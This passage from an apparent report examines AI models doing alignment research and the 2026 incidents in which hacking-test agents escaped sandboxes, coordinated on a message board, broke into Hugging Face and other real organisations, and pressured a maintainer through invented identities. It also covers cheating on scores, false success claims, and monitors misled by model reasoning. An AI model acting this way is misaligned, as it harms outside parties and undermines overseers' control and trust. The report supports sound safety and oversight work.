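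He worries mostly about conceptual research, where people have a much weaker record. Experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it is unclear whose judgement an AI should learn from. The field is also young and has few examples to train on. Mistakes may also do more harm. If a flawed idea about making models more capable ruins a training run, the company can try again, but a flawed safety case could lead it to release a dangerous system. He considers alignment research, or at least the conceptual part, unusually hard to evaluate compared with other protective work such as cybersecurity and forecasting.

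### Assumptions inside the experiments

One reply is that empirical and conceptual research are less separate than this suggests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

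Many experiments that look clear-cut depend on judgement calls. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, and decide whether a particular response counts. The developer may see only a table of results, and some of the AI's decisions may be mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an AI running the test might give a file a name that reveals its purpose, so the model under test can recognise that it is being tested.

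Scientists can also share an assumption without good evidence for it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers lack a safe way to do this, since the decisive test of a wrong conclusion might be the release of a misaligned system.

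The problem gets worse when developers combine many studies into one verdict. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new model is unsafe, and each of ten studies would wrongly clear an unsafe model 30% of the time but always clear a safe one. If the studies' mistakes are independent, ten clean results reduce the chance that the model is unsafe to about one in 680,000. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption and would clear any model. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about one in 80, and more studies that share the assumption would hardly reduce it.

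Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research, although human researchers share assumptions too. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots here too, and training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in alignment research. The evidence Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models mostly concerns cruder failures. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. They acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

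None of this requires an AI that wants the research to fail; deliberate sabotage would call for still stricter checks.

Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it could, but Carlsmith points out that empirical knowledge often supports predictions about untested cases. For example, he can be confident that Bob wouldn't stab him if given a knife, without handing Bob a knife to find out. He also says that if a conceptual advance makes no predictions, it may be less useful than its supporters think.

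The example of Bob works because people have long experience of humans and what they do with knives. They have much less experience to show which findings about today's models will hold for more capable ones. But Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, however many experiments go into it, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. The objection about hidden assumptions is strongest for this conceptual part. Repeating an experiment differently may expose a doubtful decision in it, but an assumption behind the whole safety case can go unnoticed however many times the experiments are repeated.

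### Ten failures with a score

Anthropic's automated researchers have produced some of the best evidence for optimism about empirical work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

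Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before testing it. Another AI checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed:

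share closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the training has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for two benchmarks means multiplying the shares and taking the square root. Closing 50% of both gaps scores 50%, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other scores 30%, and making no progress on one scores zero. This discouraged the agents from concentrating on the easiest test. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

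The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so using several different benchmarks mattered a lot.

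The agents sometimes tried to get a better score without a better method. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. These people had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

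According to the paper, the contest was unfair. The agents could read their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, so they couldn't fix a setting that turned out badly. A second attempt might have helped on the three of the seven failures where no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Luck tends to inflate the best of many noisy scores. If random variation had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four about 3 points better. Results on the unseen benchmark show that the agents' gains weren't all luck, but don't show how people would have done with the same number of attempts.

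The comparison does show that searching with agents is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

An early trial went further and used one model to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit that covered only the ten failures, and the released version scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used its results on this audit to choose the data, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

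### Two papers without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running the same model, Opus 4.8, research the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed. The agents had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for running the model, plus computing time for experiments.

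The AI systems did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

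The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled those of the original authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that sort would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

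AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. This makes the failures more troubling for safety research, because even honest agents could reach a badly supported conclusion. An agent asked whether a model ever deceives its users would make the same mistake if it tried six weak tests, found nothing and concluded that the model was honest. Nguyen could see the mistake because he had spent months on the question, but hospital staff reading the summary probably couldn't.

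Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent found realistic data. The team plans further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

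### What a score changes

Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the model alone can't explain why one went well and the other badly. The studies also differed in that the Anthropic agents worked in teams and only had to improve on an untrained model, while the others had to satisfy demanding reviewers. Even so, the score probably accounts for much of the difference in results.

When a program scores each idea, an agent can have 149 poor ideas and one good one without knowing which is good, because the program discards the poor ones after half an hour of training each. Without a score, the agent has to decide whether a failed experiment means that the idea was wrong or the test was too weak, and whether a criticism calls for a caveat or a fresh start. An expert also needs days to judge each attempt, so nobody will judge 150 of them.

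The score still depends on human judgement, because people first had to decide that a set of benchmarks was a good measure of deception. If they chose badly, the agents will efficiently optimise the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues also point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

AI reviewers might eventually provide a score for open-ended research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they reliably rejected the two papers tested, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. AI reviewers would also have to recognise good work, including work that reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

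### When to defer to AI

At some point, developers may want to rely on AI research that they can't check. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers what would make this reasonable. Full deference means letting AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Developers could also defer only on some tasks, which Redwood Research expects to matter well before full deference does.

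The AIs must not secretly work against their overseers. They must also try to do what their overseers want on large, confusing tasks where nobody can effectively check the output, and they need sound judgement where they get little or no feedback. The essay's rough standard is an AI that matches top human experts in safety research and in judgement throughout what would be years of human work. By that standard, the agents that wrote the two rejected papers would fall short even if their aims were excellent.

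Developers would have to infer these qualities from how the AI behaves on tasks they can check. Such tests could mislead if the AI recognises them or behaves well only to pass, and the essay mostly assumes that developers have dealt with this separately. Even then, they need evidence that good behaviour on these tasks carries over to tasks they can't check. The essay favours deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because such AIs are easier for people to oversee.

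The first AI to do safety research doesn't have to be perfect. If it is good enough, it will find some of its own faults and build a successor with fewer. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this works a "Basin of Good Deference". Errors can also grow as they pass from one system to the next. For example, an AI that misunderstands honesty may design a poor honesty test, approve a successor that passes it, and leave that successor to design the next test.

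Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AI's judgement contains 5 units of error. If each generation passes on 20% less error than it received, about 0.5 units remain after ten generations, but if each passes on 20% more, the error grows to about 31 units. The two cases might be hard to tell apart in the first generation or two, especially if the AIs themselves are measuring the error.

Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. The essay's author guesses that the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over outside dangers, but only if the start is good. The essay also says that deferring in a hurry would pose huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better.

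### Which parts demand most

Safety research contains jobs with very different demands, as this table suggests. The ratings are judgements based on how people could check each job.

| Part of the research | Example | Main check | Alignment demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence of danger | A question that makes a model lie | Ask the model the question | Low |
| Improving a fixed score | A training method that reduces sycophancy | Tests the AI hasn't seen | Fairly low |
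| Designing and interpreting experiments | Deciding whether honesty in tests will carry over to real use | Expert review and further experiments | Fairly high |
| Making the overall assessment | Concluding that a new model is safe to release | Argument about all the evidence | High |

Evidence of danger is the easiest conclusion to check because, like a software flaw that causes a crash, it can be reproduced. If an AI reports that a certain question makes a model lie, an engineer can ask the model that question herself, though she still has to decide how much the example matters. A false alarm may delay a useful system, but it won't lead anyone to trust a bad one. As with software flaws, a report that nothing was found is much harder to check, and it becomes part of the overall assessment.

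Developers could therefore give AI the first two jobs and keep the other two for people. This would keep the required trust fairly low, provided that people choose the questions and understand the results well enough to combine them. The difficulty is the number of studies people would have to review. If an assessment drew on 200 AI-written studies and each took an expert two days to review, that would take 400 working days. The developer might ask an AI to pick the 20 most important studies, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that everyone would then depend on the AI's judgement of what matters.

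Splitting up the overall assessment is harder, because someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is and work out which findings share assumptions. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods for dividing hard questions into easier ones don't handle that last step well. They suggest having an AI produce a few new studies from which another AI can predict the conclusions of the whole collection. People would then have less to read, and the accuracy of the predictions would provide a score. But the predictions could be perfectly accurate even if the new studies repeat an error that runs through the whole collection.

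Carlsmith suggests that people could avoid slowing the research down by evaluating the work as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem. This may be enough for a training method that somebody can test again next month. But the developer would do better to wait until people have understood and approved the argument before trusting a new system with the next round of research, even though waiting gives up much of the speed that made AI researchers attractive.

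## Testing models for hacking ability: a protective purpose with offensive means

Before a developer can argue that a new model is safe to release, it has to find out what the model could do for an attacker. Developers and government institutes therefore have models attack practice targets. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a secret, called the flag, on a machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. If the model does well, the developer can add safeguards or limit who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

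Defenders can also treat the results as a warning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Zero Energy, a practice network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Nobody defended the network during the test, so the result doesn't show that the models could beat a capable security team. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre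 told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

These tests have a protective purpose, but during them the model acts as an intruder would. In 2026, several models acted this way against real organisations.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models, mainly an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a very hard hacking test. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was not allowed to use the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past this isolation, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

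In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on a six-day investigation at OpenAI for the AI evaluation organisation METR and for Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, which gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

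Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team got an alert about unusual activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Earlier, in late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and the internet, and on 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them. Partly because of the incident, OpenAI paused some training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

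OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it began this review. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of one company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

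AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

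| Tester | How the agents reached the internet | Safeguards during the tests | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got past the isolation | Fewer than in its public products, and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | A security alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A faulty set-up left a connection open | Misuse filters off | A search of old transcripts |
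| AISI | AISI gave them access on purpose | Developers' misuse filters off | A security alert |

The testers removed safeguards to measure what the underlying model could do. If a filter stops an attack halfway, they can't tell whether the model could have finished it.

### Faults in the tests

Some tasks made misbehaviour more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.

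Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and didn't say which systems were off limits. In one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so a model that couldn't reach the practice target found the real company instead. Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

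Better supervision would also have helped. OpenAI found that the monitoring it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

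### What the models contributed

Faulty tests can't explain why some models behaved worse than others in the same test. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two, both from one run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used, but the gap is large. Some agents also overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

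In September, Anthropic (2026) revised its first judgement, which had relied too much on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It now identifies two alignment failures: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

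Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour and any model that concluded the exercise was simulated was correct. Anthropic thinks training explains part of the difference. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had dropped them partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now calls this a mistake.

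None of the investigations found an agent with hostile aims. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an agent can be misaligned without being hostile, and OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack anyone. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued for the sake of its goal, while others saw the same messages and refused to take part. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The evidence supports that conclusion for Anthropic's and AISI's incidents too, even though better isolation would probably have prevented the harm.

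### Why the purpose doesn't lower the demand

Suppose the hospital's engineer wants to know how easily an attacker could break into the appointment system. She could have an AI attack a copy of the system on a disconnected machine, where the worst likely result is a broken copy, or attack the live network, where it might shut down a ward. Both tests have the same purpose, but the second demands much more alignment because of what the AI can reach and what it does there. Least privilege therefore matters at least as much in a test as in ordinary work.

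The tolerable rate of attempted break-ins also depends on the number of runs. Anthropic found six bad runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%. Suppose a developer does 100,000 runs a year and will tolerate one break-in. If every agent has an open internet connection, the tolerable rate of attempts is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%, about a quarter of the rate Anthropic found. If isolation stops 99 attempts in 100, the tolerable rate rises to 0.1%. This assumes that isolation fails independently in each run. At OpenAI, agents told one another how to get out, so one success could undo the isolation for many.

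The harm that testing prevents is some reason to raise T, the tolerated loss, as people might for missile defence, since releasing an untested model is also dangerous. But OpenAI's own tolerance was the wrong figure to use, because the losses in these incidents fell partly on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests.

Testers also have less reason than most users to trust the model. They run these tests because they don't yet know what it can do, and often before they know how it behaves under pressure. A test that is safe only if the model is well aligned therefore assumes alignment that nobody has established. AISI similarly concluded that containment should work even if the model tries to escape.

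### The objection that an AI may act outside its task

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been assigned only to solve practice problems. A ranking based on that description alone would have rated the task fairly safe. Ranking jobs may seem pointless if a capable AI can turn one job into another. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of unsanctioned action "genie behavior". On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the OpenAI incident called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

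The problem may extend beyond hacking tests. Anthropic also gave models simulated software and data work that they couldn't finish without crossing the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. An AI that writes patches might do the same if it got stuck.

An AI acting outside its task still has only the access it was given for that task, plus whatever it can obtain from there. A patch-writing agent on a disconnected machine cannot reach the hospital's wards, even if it ignores its instructions completely. Anthropic's incidents support this point. The models used an open connection and fairly basic methods, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. AISI's agents provide weaker evidence. None tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems, but they already had internet access, so they never seriously tested the sandbox.

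The OpenAI incident is the best evidence for the objection. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, and they got it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. However, those flaws were in a service with internet access that OpenAI had connected to the sandboxes so that agents could install software. The access granted for the task still shaped what the agents could do, but that access was wider than OpenAI realised.

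A ranking should therefore use the access an AI could obtain, which depends on its skill and the quality of the barriers as well as its official permissions. Suppose an attempted attack causes a loss of 1 if it stays inside the sandbox and a further 10,000 if it gets out. The average loss is 2 if one attempt in 10,000 gets out, 101 if one in 100 gets out, and 10,001 with an open connection. Tasks with different barriers therefore still differ greatly in average loss. If a model could get through every barrier, these differences would mostly disappear and the objection would be right.

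Current models aren't known to be that capable, but barriers can quickly become ineffective. Zero Energy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time but never stopped GPT-6.2 Astra, so developers need to retest isolation with each new model. Models can also become less willing to cross boundaries even as they become more skilled. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's simulated software work, although a simulation is limited evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

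### Changes since July

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. Their tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each exercise has a solution. They should also tell the model not to use the internet; previously it was told only that it had no access. Before the main test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

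OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in every tool-using test of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This process is slower than a monitor that blocks actions before they happen. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

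A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled it. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI found its own reasoning monitors very effective on the Hugging Face incident, but those agents often described openly what they were doing.

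Anthropic has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation of the hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation and covers the pace of the company's research. Mistakes in setting up tests have continued. In the Zero Energy tests that AISI reported in December, a faulty router setting let the models reach protected parts of the practice network more easily than AISI had intended.

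## Rules for combining criteria into one ranking

A hacking test is easy to check because the AI either retrieves the flag or doesn't, but the test can give the AI far more access than the testers intended. Most protective tasks similarly demand little alignment by some criteria and a lot by others. Ranking them requires deciding how far a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another.

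Suppose the hospital is considering two jobs for its AI. In the first, the AI permanently deletes suspected phishing messages, which try to trick staff into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. In the second, it installs patches on office computers after a short automatic test. The engineer scores both jobs from 1 to 5 on each criterion, where 5 means the criterion greatly raises the alignment demanded. The scores are invented.

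| Criterion | Deleting phishing messages | Installing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 5 | 2 |
| Privilege | 2 | 3 |
| Time pressure | 3 | 2 |
| Dual-use knowledge | 1 | 2 |
| Omission | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 15 | 14 |
| Product | 120 | 144 |

Deleting messages demands more alignment if the engineer adds the scores, but installing patches demands more if she multiplies them. She could also use a veto, which requires a person to approve each action in any task that scores 5 on any criterion. The AI could then install patches by itself but would need approval to delete messages. Under dominance, one task ranks above another only if it demands at least as much on every criterion and more on at least one. Dominance can't rank these two tasks, because each scores higher than the other on at least one criterion.

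### Multiplying scores

Engineers have long multiplied scores in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how a product or procedure might fail. It is common in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. As Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a team draws the process as a flowchart and lists the ways each step could go wrong. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide which failures to tackle first.

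Multiplying the three scores can rank a middling failure above a catastrophe, though it looks sensible because the scores resemble the loss, the error rate and the share of uncaught errors in the tolerable-rate formula. A catastrophe that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a middling failure scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the team would deal with the middling failure first.

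That could be the right order if the catastrophe is rare enough, but we can't tell from the scores. They are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. In the hospital study by Shebl and colleagues, a probability score of 5 meant once every six months and a score of 9 meant once every three or four days, so the score less than doubles while the frequency rises about fiftyfold. Severity scores have the same problem, since few people would say that a death scored at 10 is only two and a half times as bad as an injury scored at 4. The tolerable-rate formula avoids this by multiplying actual rates and losses, though someone then has to estimate them.

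Shebl and colleagues also repeat several objections from an earlier critic of the method. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and 24 different combinations of scores give a product of 60. Small changes also have uneven effects. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but adding one point to severity raises the first product to 256 and the second only to 216. A one-point change could also reverse the order of the hospital's two jobs. If the engineer raised the dual-use score for deleting messages from 1 to 2, that job's product would double to 240.

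In 2019 the car industry replaced the risk priority number with a table of "action priorities", set out in a joint handbook from an American industry group and its German counterpart (AIAG, 2019). According to Quality Digest (2020), the table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence (how often the failure happens), then to detection. In the magazine's example, a failure that scores 10, 8 and 3 on these scales has the same product, 240, as one that scores 3, 8 and 10, but the first can kill a customer and the second causes minor annoyance. The older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, so engineers had been using a kind of veto to correct the multiplication.

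Replacing a formula with a table still leaves problems. A risk matrix is a table that rates risks as, say, low, medium or high by their frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. If frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

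For example, suppose a matrix counts a yearly probability above 50% as high, and a loss above 50 units as high. A risk is medium if only one of the two is high and low if neither is. A failure with a 60% probability and a loss of 15 is medium, with an expected loss of 9. A failure with a 40% probability and a loss of 35 is low, with an expected loss of 14. If the percentage probability and the loss add up to 75 for every risk, as they do here, every low risk has a larger expected loss than every medium one. Using the matrix to choose the larger of a low and a medium risk would then always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would be right about half the time. Protective tasks may often follow a similar pattern, with frequent small mistakes and rare disasters. The car industry's new table also sorts combinations of scores into a few categories, so some of Cox's criticism probably applies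 to it too.

### Adding and averaging

Adding scores assumes that a point on one criterion is always worth the same number of points on another, so enough good scores can offset any bad one.

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses a sum to rate "skills", which are add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. A language model scores each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Action irreversibility has a weight of 1.5, and blast radius (how far the damage could spread) has a weight of 2. Dividing the weighted total by 2.7 gives a result between 0 and 10. A skill with the top score on these two dimensions and zero on the other three gets

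(1.5 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 2.7 = 3.9

which is just low enough to count as "benign". The scheme looks for malicious skills, and a skill that could do wide and permanent damage isn't necessarily malicious, so the label may suit that purpose. It would be a poor reason to let an agent use the skill unsupervised.

Some schemes try to correct for this. *AURA* (2025) also calculates a weighted sum, but supplements it with a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, which can reveal one or two high risks behind a low average. *KYA* (2026) sums some factors and takes the maximum of others. It sums an agent's security capabilities, because an agent that can both run code and use a system's command line is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. For data sensitivity, it counts only the most sensitive data the agent handles, because medical records don't become more sensitive when the agent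 can also access ordinary internal files. This difference is a good reason to choose the arithmetic for each criterion according to how its risks interact.

An average has the same weakness as a sum. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used a language model to sort the tasks into four tiers, based on whether mistakes would be reversible, who would see the result and how much harm could follow. About a third of the conversations contained no task to assess. Of the rest, 20% were ephemeral (private and fully reversible), 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes.

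The researchers numbered the tiers from 0 to 3 and averaged them for each field of work. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average, 2.14, and academic coursework the lowest, 1.06. These averages describe well what people bring to a chatbot, but they would hide too much as a guide to the alignment demanded. A field split evenly between ephemeral and high-stakes tasks would average 1.5, the same as one split evenly between operational and consequential tasks. The average also treats a high-stakes task as three times as serious as an operational one, though the actual losses might differ by a factor of a thousand.

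### Vetoes and weakest links

A veto assumes that some faults are so serious that nothing else can offset them. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, use vetoes to help software teams decide whether a task needs an AI agent at all. A strong candidate meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can reliably set out the steps in advance.
- The information is unstructured, such as clinical notes.
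- The work involves acting on outside systems.
- People can check progress before harm occurs.
- People can limit the harm.
- The team can state in advance how much better than simpler methods the agent must be.

Some conditions rule out using an agent, no matter how many of these criteria the task meets. These conditions include outcomes that nobody can verify and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes.

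Arora and colleagues work through two examples. An agent that reviews code fails four of the six criteria, so they recommend a simpler AI tool. An agent that prepares patients to leave hospital meets all six. It compares medication lists, deals with insurers and drafts instructions for patients. Its mistakes could injure someone, but it passes the veto on high-stakes actions because a clinician has to sign off each discharge, and the agent may never sign discharge orders or send instructions to a patient itself.

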